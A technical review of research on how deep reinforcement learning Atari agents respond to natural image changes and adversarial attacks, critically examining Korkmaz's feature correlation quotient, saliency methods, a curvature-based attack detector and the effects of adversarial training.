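The quotient is also asymmetric. Let $\mathcal{L}(S)$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal as before, and let $\mathcal{L}(S')$ have 1 and 100. The direction from $S'$ is the second pixel, so $\Lambda(S', S) = 1/4$, while $\Lambda(S, S') = 1/100$. Korkmaz uses the ordinary run as $S$, so the quotient measures how much of the ordinary sensitivity the new direction captures. It doesn't measure how sensitive the policy has become on the changed frames, since multiplying all of their gradients by ten wouldn't change it.

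### The control run

Two runs of the same policy in the same game can differ by chance. Korkmaz therefore records a second unmodified run, $\hat S$, as a control and compares $\Lambda(\hat S, S)$ with the quotient for the changed run. Only the amount by which the changed run's quotient falls below $\Lambda(\hat S, S)$ counts as an effect of the change.

The control quotient is 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong, and the low value is informative. One might blame two nearly equal eigenvalues, which would let the top direction flip between runs. But if the eigenvalues are nearly equal, either direction scores close to 1. In general,

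$$\Lambda(\hat S, S) \ge 1 - \frac{2\,\|\mathcal{L}(\hat S) - \mathcal{L}(S)\|}{\lambda_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value and $\lambda_1$ belongs to $\mathcal{L}(S)$. A quotient of 0.49 means that the two Pong matrices themselves differ by at least a quarter of the top eigenvalue. Ten episodes were evidently too few to pin down the average in that game.

In Constantine and Gleich's analysis, the number of gradients needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the size of the screen isn't the main problem. The number also grows with the squared length of the longest gradient divided by the top eigenvalue, so a few frames with very long gradients can make the estimate unreliable. The analysis also assumes independent samples, but successive Atari frames are nearly identical. Constantine and Gleich recommend the bootstrap, which recomputes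 the eigenvectors on random resamples of the data to see how much they vary. For Atari, resampling whole episodes would make sense.

### What else can lower the quotient

The policy's weights are fixed in these experiments, so a fall below the control can't come from learning. Korkmaz attributes it to a change in the policy's non-robust features, but there are other possible explanations.

The agent plays the whole changed run on transformed frames, so the run contains different positions. For example, an agent that loses every point sees many serves and few long rallies. This difference in positions can lower the quotient even for a linear policy. When two actions are close in value, the gradient points along the difference between their weight vectors, so its direction in frames where "up" and "down" are close differs from its direction in frames where "up" and "stay" are close. A run with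 more frames of the second kind can have a different top eigenvector, even though the policy responds to each pixel exactly as before.

Rotation, shifts and perspective changes raise a further problem because they move objects to other pixels. In the two-pixel example, suppose a shift swaps the pixels and the policy follows the object perfectly. The gradients become $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, the two eigenvectors swap eigenvalues, and the quotient falls to 0.25, even though the policy still relies on the same object in the same way. A real network won't follow objects this precisely, but a shift of one or two pixels could greatly lower the quotient if the sensitivity is concentrated on small objects such as Pong's ball.

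A transformation can also change which frames have nearly tied actions, and so which frames dominate the average.

An emulator can save its memory at every frame, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the altered picture from the effect of different positions. The experimenter would save the positions from both runs, draw each set with and without the transformation, and compute the gradients without letting the agent play on. Each quotient would use the original ordinary run as $S$:

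| Positions taken from | Drawn as ordinary frames | Drawn as transformed frames |
|---|---|---|
| A second ordinary run | Chance variation | Chance variation and different pixels |
| The run on transformed frames | Different positions | Different pixels and different positions |

Korkmaz measured the top-left and bottom-right cells. The top-right cell is the most useful addition because it separates the effect of the picture from that of bad play. Measuring it requires only the stored frames from the control run.

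To correct for moved objects, one can undo the transformation on the gradients before averaging them. If $\Psi$ is the transformation, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the original frame as $D\Psi(s)^\top \nabla_x J$, where $D\Psi(s)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the transformed pixels with respect to the original ones. For a sideways shift, this moves each derivative back to the pixel it came from, except for pixels lost at the edge. In the two-pixel example, it restores the quotient to 1. For a change of contrast, the correction multiplies every derivative by the same number, so it does not change the gradient's direction unless some pixels have been clipped to black or white.

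### Sensitivity after a change and the cause of a failure

Even with these controls, RA-NLD measures which directions a policy is sensitive to after the frames have changed, not whether the change harmed the policy along those directions. For a linear policy with two actions, all the gradients lie along the same line, so the quotient is exactly 1 for every transformation, even one that harms the policy only because it is large.

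A more direct test would look at the displacement $\Delta = \Psi(s) - s$ that the transformation causes. The resulting rise in the loss is

$$J(\Psi(s)) - J(s) = \int_0^1 \left\langle \nabla_x J(s + t\Delta),\, \Delta \right\rangle dt,$$

with the original greedy action as the target throughout. One could compute the share of this rise that comes from the component of $\Delta$ along the principal sensitive direction, then do the same for an attack. If both shares were high, the two failures would run through the same direction in a much stronger sense than a high quotient can show. The integral also covers large changes, whereas RA-NLD's gradients describe only the immediate neighbourhood of each frame.

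### Saliency maps and occlusion

Most work on which parts of its input an agent uses relies on saliency maps, which colour each part of a frame by its importance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides these maps into those based on gradients, those based on disturbing parts of the image, and those from attention mechanisms built into the network. A saliency map usually describes one frame, and a person has to interpret it. RA-NLD combines thousands of frames into one direction and a number, which makes it harder to choose convenient examples.

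Some saliency methods barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradients changed a lot. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives during the backward pass, produced almost the same map throughout, and it resembled the output of an edge detector. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used, and that both methods passed a version with specially designed tasks. RA-NLD uses plain gradients, which passed both versions, but averaging could still bring out patterns that come from the network's architecture or the fixed layout of the screen. Computing the eigenvector for an untrained network would check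 this.

Occlusion methods cover or blur one region at a time and record how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* tested its blurring method on agents trained on frames with added "hint" pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and the resulting maps correctly highlighted the hints. In Pong, the maps showed that one agent was sensitive to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. This roughly matches the strip in Korkmaz's image, although the two agents used different algorithms and networks.

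However, the choice of covering affects the result. A grey square removes information but also adds edges. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested maps by hiding the whole frame, then uncovering the pixels each map ranked as most important first. A good map should quickly restore the agent's estimate of future reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 when the test also hid pixels in black, against 0.53 for random maps. When the test hid pixels with random noise, the same method scored 0.54, against 0.85 for random maps. RA-NLD needs no covering, but its user must choose a softmax temperature.

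Huber and colleagues also found that the blurring method depended only weakly on the network's output layer, because it counts changes in all the action outputs. Measuring only the chosen action's output largely fixed this. A Q-network's outputs combine how good the situation is with how much better one action is than another, and different methods suited each of these two parts. Most maps highlighted the displayed score, which helps predict future reward, but those from a method designed to isolate the chosen action did not. RA-NLD's loss likewise isolates the choice of action.

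A saliency map can be accurate and still support a wrong explanation of an agent's behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experiments. They tested such claims by changing the game. In Breakout, a gap in the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps, but the saliency weakened when they moved the gap to the left. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the displayed score in four ways. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. The same caution applies to the feature correlation quotient, because similar sensitivity before and after a change doesn't imply similar behaviour.

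Beylier, Selder and colleagues avoid several of these problems in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They add up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or the bricks, and use the same set of frames throughout training, so any change in saliency must come from the weights. They then test the result by changing the game. In Breakout, about 60% of the DQN agents' saliency was on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the bricks almost completely ruined the DQN agents' play and left the others unaffected. Recolouring the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

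Adding up sensitivity by object would also help with tilted screens, because the ball's outline moves with the ball. But someone has to label the objects, and this method would miss a fragile pattern that belongs to no object. A differentiable emulator might eventually replace the labels. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents an emulator that reproduces all 64 supported games exactly and lets approximate gradients pass from the screen back to the console's memory. Chaining those gradients to a policy's own would give the policy's sensitivity to the ball's stored position, whichever pixels the ball occupies.

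## Do natural changes and attacks expose the same directions?

In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz applied RA-NLD to trained Atari agents under four attacks and five natural changes. This is the closest any published experiment has come to testing whether the two kinds of failure involve the same features. Nearly all of these modifications changed the policy's principal sensitive direction, but in most cases the results don't show whether an attack and a natural change lead to the same new direction.

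The agents were double DQNs with the duelling design and prioritised replay, playing Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong. Korkmaz collected each set of frames over ten episodes. Two of the attacks, Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net, also appear in the 2022 study. DeepFool approximates the decision boundaries near a frame as flat, moves the frame to the closest boundary, and repeats this until the action changes. The Nesterov momentum attack takes repeated gradient steps, carrying over part of the previous step each time and using the gradient at a point slightly ahead. Korkmaz chose attack settings that reduced the reward as much as possible. The natural changes are those from the 2023 study, except the sideways shift.

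### Quotients in four games

The table gives the feature correlation quotient between each modified run and the original ordinary run, with Korkmaz's margins of error. The control is a second ordinary run.

| Frames | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unmodified) | 0.992 ± 0.002 | 0.836 ± 0.012 | 0.765 ± 0.039 | 0.493 ± 0.039 |
| *Attacks* | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.950 ± 0.021 | 0.284 ± 0.023 | 0.162 ± 0.022 | 0.041 ± 0.041 |
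| Nesterov momentum | 0.787 ± 0.022 | 0.341 ± 0.024 | 0.383 ± 0.031 | 0.344 ± 0.020 |
| DeepFool | 0.687 ± 0.030 | 0.175 ± 0.044 | 0.535 ± 0.031 | 0.328 ± 0.029 |
| Elastic-net | 0.726 ± 0.059 | 0.309 ± 0.052 | 0.525 ± 0.078 | 0.105 ± 0.063 |
| *Natural changes* | | | | |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.868 ± 0.027 | 0.310 ± 0.043 | 0.437 ± 0.033 | 0.168 ± 0.043 |
| Compression | 0.906 ± 0.237 | 0.388 ± 0.022 | 0.244 ± 0.020 | 0.493 ± 0.019 |
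| Rotation | 0.138 ± 0.008 | 0.295 ± 0.006 | 0.335 ± 0.005 | 0.136 ± 0.003 |
| Perspective | 0.301 ± 0.028 | 0.172 ± 0.031 | 0.331 ± 0.027 | 0.428 ± 0.020 |
| Blur | 0.266 ± 0.015 | 0.095 ± 0.013 | 0.250 ± 0.016 | 0.085 ± 0.008 |

The margin for compression in Freeway is far larger than any other and is probably a misprint for 0.024.

Freeway is not good evidence for a separate weakness, because the quotients for attacks and natural changes overlap. The attacks leave quotients of 0.69 to 0.95, and compression and altered brightness and contrast fall within that range. Rotation, perspective changes and blur leave only 0.14 to 0.30. In BankHeist, all four attacks fall within the range of the natural changes, while in RoadRunner all the natural changes fall within the range of the attacks. The ranges also overlap in Pong.

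If natural changes generally moved the sensitive direction further than attacks do, they would have lower quotients. Among the 80 possible pairs of a natural change and an attack in the same game, the natural change has the lower quotient in 46, only slightly more than half.

Most individual modifications don't behave consistently across games either. Carlini-Wagner has the highest quotient of the four attacks in Freeway and the lowest in RoadRunner and Pong. DeepFool has the lowest in Freeway and BankHeist but the highest in RoadRunner. Blur is the main exception, with quotients below 0.27 in every game.

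Blur is also easier to interpret than rotation or a change of perspective. Those two changes move objects to other pixels, which can lower the quotient by itself. Freeway may be particularly prone to this because the player's chicken only moves up and down in one narrow column. Blur leaves objects where they are, so a low quotient under blur is better evidence that the policy responds to something different, although the agent may also have reached different positions.

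In Pong, Korkmaz reports nearly identical quotients for compression (0.49341) and the control (0.4934). Such a close match is surprising when the margins are 0.019 and 0.039, so a copying error is possible. The quotient for perspective, 0.428, is also close enough to the control's that the difference could be due to chance.

Yet both changes made the Pong agent lose almost every point in Korkmaz's 2023 tests. If the 2024 agent did as badly, a policy can fail this way while its main sensitivity stays roughly the same. This could happen if compression changes the frames a lot along directions the policy was already sensitive to. Such a failure would also mean that bad play alone doesn't have to lower the quotient, which would make the low values for blur and rotation in Pong somewhat more convincing.

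The quotient seems to be a poor guide to damage in Freeway too. The standard agent that Sun and colleagues tested did worse with altered brightness and contrast, scoring 23, than with a 1-degree rotation, scoring 26.6. In Korkmaz's agent, the quotient was 0.868 for brightness and contrast and 0.138 for rotation. This comparison is rough because the agents and settings differ.

### The images of Pong

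In Korkmaz's images of the principal sensitive directions, compression leaves the highlighted strip around the agent's paddle in place, while rotation, blur, a change of perspective, or altered brightness and contrast moves it elsewhere. Among the attacks, Nesterov momentum gives the image most similar to the ordinary one, while Carlini-Wagner leaves a distinctive pattern. In Pong, Nesterov momentum also has the highest quotient and Carlini-Wagner the lowest. In BankHeist, Korkmaz found that three of the attacks rank in the same order by visual similarity as by quotient.

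The agreement between images and numbers is not perfect. Perspective moves the highlighted region in Pong, but its quotient is 87% of the control's.

Chance variation may explain this. If $\theta$ is the angle between the principal sensitive directions of two runs, the quotient is at least $\cos^2\theta$, because the part of one direction that lies along the other contributes that much by itself. The control's quotient of 0.493 therefore implies an angle of at least 45 degrees between two ordinary Pong runs. An image from the second ordinary run could look quite different from one from the first, and readers would need that image to judge how much of the movement in the other images comes from the changes themselves.

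### What unequal quotients prove

Korkmaz concludes that natural changes introduce "different sets of correlated non-robust features compared to adversarial attacks". However, every quotient in the paper compares a modified run with an ordinary one, not a natural change with an attack. Natural changes and attacks could therefore expose the same direction, even if that direction is far from the ordinary one.

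A three-pixel screen makes this concrete. Let the sensitivity matrix for ordinary frames be

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that the principal sensitive direction is the first pixel. If the second pixel becomes the principal direction when the screen tilts, the quotient is $1/4$. An attack after which the second pixel is the principal direction also gives $1/4$, and so does one after which the third pixel is. The tilt and the attack therefore have equal quotients whether their directions are identical or at right angles.

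Unequal quotients are more informative. Both use the same ordinary run as their reference, so two identical directions would have to score the same. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the natural direction and the attack direction, then

$$\left| \Lambda(S_{\text{nat}}, S) - \Lambda(S_{\text{att}}, S) \right| \le \sin\varphi.$$

To see why, let $v$ and $w$ be the two directions, and let $M = \mathcal{L}(S)/\lambda_1$, whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. The difference between the quotients is the trace of $M(vv^\top - ww^\top)$. Since the only non-zero eigenvalues of $vv^\top - ww^\top$ are $\sin\varphi$ and $-\sin\varphi$, the absolute value of this trace is at most $\sin\varphi$.

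Applying this bound to Korkmaz's figures, and ignoring their margins of error, gives the smallest possible angle for any pair:

| Game | Pair | Difference in quotient | Smallest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Carlini-Wagner and rotation | 0.812 | 54° |
| Freeway | DeepFool and rotation | 0.549 | 33° |
| Freeway | Brightness and contrast, and rotation | 0.729 | 47° |
| RoadRunner | Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool | 0.373 | 22° |
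| Pong | Carlini-Wagner and compression | 0.453 | 27° |
| BankHeist | Elastic-net, and brightness and contrast | 0.0003 | 0° |

Korkmaz's conclusion is therefore correct for some pairs. In Freeway, the direction under rotation must differ from the direction under each of the four attacks. But it also differs by at least 47 degrees from the direction under brightness and contrast, which are also natural changes. In RoadRunner, the directions under two attacks are at least 22 degrees apart. The evidence supports the claim that different modifications expose different directions, but not that the main division is between natural changes and attacks.

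For some pairs, such as the elastic-net attack and the brightness and contrast change in BankHeist, the figures are compatible with any angle from 0 to 90 degrees between the two directions. This also limits how well the quotient can help identify types of attack, a use that Korkmaz suggests. A quotient of about 0.31 in BankHeist could come from an attack or from a change in brightness and contrast.

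### The missing comparison

The comparison that would test the claim directly is

$$\Lambda(S_{\text{nat}}, S_{\text{att}}) = \frac{\mathcal{G}_{\text{nat}}^\top\, \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{att}})\, \mathcal{G}_{\text{nat}}}{\lambda_1(S_{\text{att}})},$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\text{nat}}$ is the principal sensitive direction on naturally changed frames and $\lambda_1(S_{\text{att}})$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{L}(S_{\text{att}})$. It measures how much of the policy's sensitivity on attacked frames the natural direction captures. In the three-pixel example, it equals 1 if the tilt and the attack both make the second pixel dominant. If the attack makes the third pixel dominant instead, with 1, 1 and 4 on the diagonal of its matrix, the result is $1/4$.

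Interpreting the result would require two reference values. A second run under the same attack would show how high the quotient can get despite chance variation. The score of the ordinary direction on the attacked frames, $\Lambda(S, S_{\text{att}})$, would show how much of the match is unrelated to the natural change.

If the natural direction scored about as high as the second attacked run and well above the ordinary direction, and a random direction scored much lower, then the natural change and the attack would have brought out the same new sensitivity. That would strongly support the view that both failures come from the same fragile features.

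The match means less if the ordinary direction scores just as high, because both modifications would then have left the policy's main direction of sensitivity roughly unchanged. This may have happened in Freeway. If the second-largest eigenvalue there were a tenth of the largest, the quotients of 0.950 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.906 for compression would mean their directions were within 33 degrees of each other and both close to the ordinary direction. With a larger second eigenvalue, the two directions could be much further apart.

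A low score would favour the view that natural change is a separate weakness, at least for the leading directions. For rotation and perspective, one would first have to move each derivative back to the pixel it came from. The policy might also share weaker sensitivities between the two sets of frames. To check this, one could take the top $k$ directions on the naturally changed frames, $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and compute

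$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^k v_j^\top \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{att}})\, v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^k \lambda_j(S_{\text{att}})}.$$

This is the sensitivity that those $k$ directions capture on attacked frames, divided by the most that any $k$ perpendicular directions could capture. When $k = 1$, this is the ordinary quotient.

The quotient isn't symmetric, so the reverse comparison, $\Lambda(S_{\text{att}}, S_{\text{nat}})$, could give a different result. For example, the attack direction might score high on tilted frames while the tilt direction scores low on attacked frames. With the screen tilted, the policy would then still be sensitive to the attack direction, and it would be at least as sensitive to the tilt direction. Training that removed only the sensitivity to attacks would leave the policy vulnerable to the tilt.

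DeepFool would be especially useful for this test. The principal sensitive direction need not match the direction in which an attacker moved the frame. But DeepFool stops just after the action changes, where the old and new actions have almost equal values. If the other actions have much lower values, the loss gradient there is proportional to the difference between the gradients of those two action values, and DeepFool's last step follows the same line. The principal sensitive direction for DeepFool therefore comes close to summarising the attack's movements. The connection is looser for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Korkmaz set to continue well past the point where the action changes.

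Pairing each of the five natural changes with each of the four attacks gives 20 pairs per game. Each pair has two quotients, one for each order, which makes 40. Anyone who kept the gradients from the original runs could compute these quotients and would need new runs only for the repeats that serve as controls.

### Detection by local curvature

Attacked frames might also differ from naturally changed ones in how the loss curves around them. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use this curvature to detect attacks. For each frame $s$, their method takes a small step $\eta$ and measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction:

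$$C(s) = J(s+\eta) - J(s) - \langle \nabla J(s), \eta \rangle \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^\top H \eta, \qquad \eta = \epsilon\, \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla J(s))}{\|\nabla J(s)\|_2}.$$

$J$ is again the cross-entropy loss, with the greedy action in $s$ as its target, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ with respect to the pixels. A negative $C(s)$ means the loss curves downwards along the step. The method records the mean and standard deviation of $C$ over an ordinary run, then flags any frame where $C$ is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from that mean. It needs one gradient and two policy evaluations per frame, and no training on examples of attacks.

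An attacker searches for a frame that makes a wrong action look best while staying close to the original. If the search ends at a local minimum of the attacker's loss plus the distance from the original, that sum can't curve downwards in any direction. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove that if the distance term curves upwards by at most $c$, the attacker's loss can curve downwards by at most $c$. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary frames, because training adjusts the network's weights and does not search over pixels. In the experiments, $C$ was generally negative on ordinary frames and clearly higher on attacked ones, as expected.

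However, the proof explains the result only loosely. DQNs normally use rectified linear units, which keep positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The action values of such a network are linear in the pixels except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. Between kinks, $J$ either curves upwards or is linear, so the theorem's limit holds for ordinary frames too. The negative values of $C$ must come from kinks that the step crosses. Ordinary frames may have more or sharper kinks nearby, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

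The detector worked well when Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested it in seven Atari games, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary frames. They compared it with a simpler method that measures how much the loss changes after a small random step. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the games.

| Attack | Curvature | Random step |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.4–100% | 41.3–99.0% |
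| Fast gradient sign with momentum | 91.0–100% | 47.0–99.1% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 57.4–99.7% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 26.8–93.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 11.9–78.5% |
| Elastic-net | 68.7–94.3% | 21.2–74.3% |

Another test used a Carlini-Wagner attack built to lower $C$ while changing the agent's action, and tuned to keep at least 90% of its impact. Detection fell from 85.0% to 71.2% in Pong and from 72.3% to 38.1% in Seaquest. The attacker can therefore evade the detector some of the time, but trying harder to evade it made the attack less effective.

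All six methods in the table compute perturbations from the policy. The main experiments do not include a tilted, blurred or brighter screen, so we don't know whether the detector would flag one. The theory gives no reason to expect that it would, since a tilted frame isn't found by minimising a loss. If the detector flagged only about 1% of tilted frames, attacked and tilted frames would differ at least in local curvature, even when both ruin the agent's play. If it flagged many, we would need to know whether $C$ was unusually high, as it is under attack, or unusually low, because the detector flags both. Even a match in curvature wouldn't show that the policy is sensitive to the same directions in both cases.

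Research on image classifiers suggests that unfamiliar inputs can change curvature too. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares familiar images with images from other datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 6.1 times higher on fairly similar unfamiliar images and 16.9 times higher on very different ones. However, this is curvature with respect to the network's weights, and the curvature Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measure, which is with respect to the pixels, could behave differently.

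Sun and colleagues tested other detectors on natural changes. Two of them flag unusually large differences between successive frames. In Freeway, both missed a 1-degree rotation and a one-pixel shift. This makes sense, since a constant tilt affects every frame in the same way and barely changes the differences between them. Both detectors also missed a PGD attack of 1/255 but caught one of 15/255.

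Sun and colleagues got a different result with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and reconstructs it. They trained it on ordinary frames so that it would reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. Its error ranged from 5.8 to 15.3 on four natural changes but was only about 1 on their own attack, which uses a diffusion model to generate realistic but false frames, such as a road with an extra car. By this measure, the attack's frames look more ordinary than the naturally changed ones.

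### Replication

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the 2024 quotients or published a critique of them. Sun and colleagues come closest, but they measured how much score agents lost and how visible the changes were, not sensitive directions. They describe the curvature detector but don't test it. They also found that Korkmaz's natural changes can ruin a Pong agent's performance, which confirms the failure but doesn't test Korkmaz's explanation of which features are behind it.

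Korkmaz's later work does not seem to make the missing comparison either. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a theory of what adversarial training does to a policy, which is a different question.

A replication could start with Freeway, where the control quotient of 0.99 suggests little chance variation and rotation is already known to differ from all four attacks. Pong would need more episodes per run. The replication could also include the diffusion-based attack from Sun and colleagues. Its frames look ordinary but depend on the policy, so it could help show whether the sensitive direction changes when a frame is unfamiliar or when it is computed to mislead the agent.

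## Does adversarial training help or harm under natural change?

In image classifiers, adversarial training improves accuracy under some natural changes and lowers it under others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, working mainly with CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Adversarially trained classifiers handle noise and many kinds of blur better than standard ones, but fog and altered contrast worse. At the strongest contrast setting, accuracy was 85.66% with standard training and 55.29% with adversarial training.

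The proposed explanation is spatial frequency. Noise has a much larger share of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do, and many kinds of blur mainly affect fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter broad areas of light and dark, which correspond to low frequencies. If adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas, it should help with noise and these kinds of blur but do harm with fog and contrast changes.

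Yin and colleagues tested this by adding a single wave pattern of fixed $\ell_2$ length to each image and recording the error rate for each frequency. The standard classifier was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When random noise from a narrow band of the lowest frequencies was added, the standard classifier made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Because the wave patterns all had the same length, these tests show that sensitivity to the lowest frequencies rose in absolute terms, not just as a share of total sensitivity.

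The frequencies that a change affects are only a rough guide to whether training will help. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on images with random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The classifier became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for standard training.

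Later work also suggests caution about carrying the pattern over to other networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure frequency sensitivity from the input gradient $g$. They take its Fourier transform $\hat g$ and compute the share of the power at each distance $k$ from zero frequency:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |\hat g(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |\hat g(u,v)|^2}.$$

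With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles, so by the chain rule $\hat g$ is the gradient with respect to the strengths of the waves. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the shares depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so an Atari policy might respond to adversarial training differently from a classifier of photographs.

### Where the sensitivities move

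*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) looked for a similar shift in Atari agents trained with the penalty from Zhang and colleagues. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's actions had more of their energy at low frequencies for these agents than for standard ones. The perturbations changed every pixel by less than 1/255, the size the penalty is meant to cover, so the frames where the attacks succeeded can't have had valid certificates.

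This result is weaker than the one for classifiers, because it doesn't show that the policies became more sensitive to low frequencies. Suppose the best action leads by 1, and the lead falls by 1 for each unit of some low-frequency pattern and by 3 for each unit of a high-frequency one. The smallest perturbation that eliminates the lead has a norm of 0.32, with 90% of its energy in the high-frequency pattern. If training reduces the high-frequency effect from 3 to 0.5, the smallest perturbation has a norm of 0.89, with 80% of its energy in the low-frequency pattern. But a purely low-frequency perturbation still needs a norm of 1 to eliminate the lead, so the policy is no more sensitive to low frequencies than it was before training. Adding waves of different frequencies but the same norm to Atari frames, as Yin and colleagues did with photographs, would show whether sensitivity to low frequencies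 actually increased.

The 2021 paper also maps sensitivity pixel by pixel. The method, called KMAP, sets one pixel to zero, finds the action $a_{ij}(s)$ that the agent then prefers, and looks up the value of that action in the original frame:

$$K(i,j) = \sum_s \left[ Q(s, a^*(s)) - Q(s, a_{ij}(s)) \right].$$

A pixel scores above zero only if blacking it out changes the agent's decision in at least one frame. In RoadRunner, the standard agent's sensitive pixels lay in several rows of the screen that the player can't reach, while the adversarially trained agent's lay in a single column elsewhere. In Freeway, the standard agent's sensitive pixels lay along the player's route, while the adversarially trained agent's formed a regular grid. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates new ones, and suggests the new ones have less to do with playing well.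 The grid might also reflect the regular spacing at which the network's filters sample the image.

BankHeist is the exception. Korkmaz found a similar pattern in both agents and interpreted it as a sensitivity that survived adversarial training. The standard agent's pattern covers the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. The adversarially trained agent's pattern has a similar shape but is about six pixels away, so it is unclear whether the two agents respond to the same feature.

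Korkmaz measures how widely each map spreads by dividing its $\ell_1$ norm by its $\ell_2$ norm. For a map spread evenly over $k$ pixels, this ratio is $\sqrt{k}$, so squaring it gives an effective number of sensitive pixels out of 7,056:

| Game | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

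Sensitivity to single pixels is much more concentrated after adversarial training. Overall sensitivity may have risen or fallen, because concentration is measured as a ratio that stays the same when every entry of a sensitivity map is multiplied by ten.

A second kind of map, HMAP, uses the cross-entropy between the action probabilities before and after a pixel is set to zero. Its ratio is almost exactly 84, the maximum, for both kinds of agent in all four games. This is probably because the cross-entropy includes the entropy of the original probabilities, which is the same for every pixel and likely much larger than the differences between pixels. Subtracting that entropy would make the map more useful.

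### Scores under natural change

The 2023 paper has the most direct evidence. Korkmaz applied the six natural changes to agents trained in three ways in BankHeist and Pong, with the same settings used to test standard agents. The table gives the impact. "Penalty" refers to the method of Zhang and colleagues.

| Change | BankHeist: standard | BankHeist: penalty | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: standard | Pong: penalty | Pong: RADIAL |
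|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

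In 32 of the 36 cases, the agent lost at least 95% of its score. Adversarial training didn't protect the agents in these cases, but nearly all of them failed completely, so we can't tell from these cases which kind of agent is more fragile.

The other four cases all involve adversarially trained agents, and three of them involve blur. In BankHeist, the agent trained with the penalty lost almost none of its performance under blur, while the standard agent lost nearly all of it. This is the largest difference in the table, and it counts against Korkmaz's claim that adversarial training makes policies more fragile. It fits the pattern in classifiers, where adversarial training helps with blur. But the RADIAL agent got no such benefit in BankHeist, so adversarial training doesn't reliably protect agents against blur.

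The comparison may be biased in favour of the adversarially trained agents. If Korkmaz chose the settings by trial and error on standard agents, as seems likely, the changes are probably closer to the worst case for standard agents than for adversarially trained ones. Korkmaz points out that the settings were not optimised against adversarial training.

Tests that vary the size of each change give better evidence of harm than the table, because they include changes mild enough that one agent still performs well. Raising the screen's brightness by any amount from 3.1 to 20 levels had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained policy and a negligible effect on the standard policy. Korkmaz also varied contrast, rotation and compression, and reports that the adversarially trained policies were less robust over a wide range of settings.

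The brightness result fits the frequency explanation well, because adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the zero-frequency component, the lowest frequency in the image.

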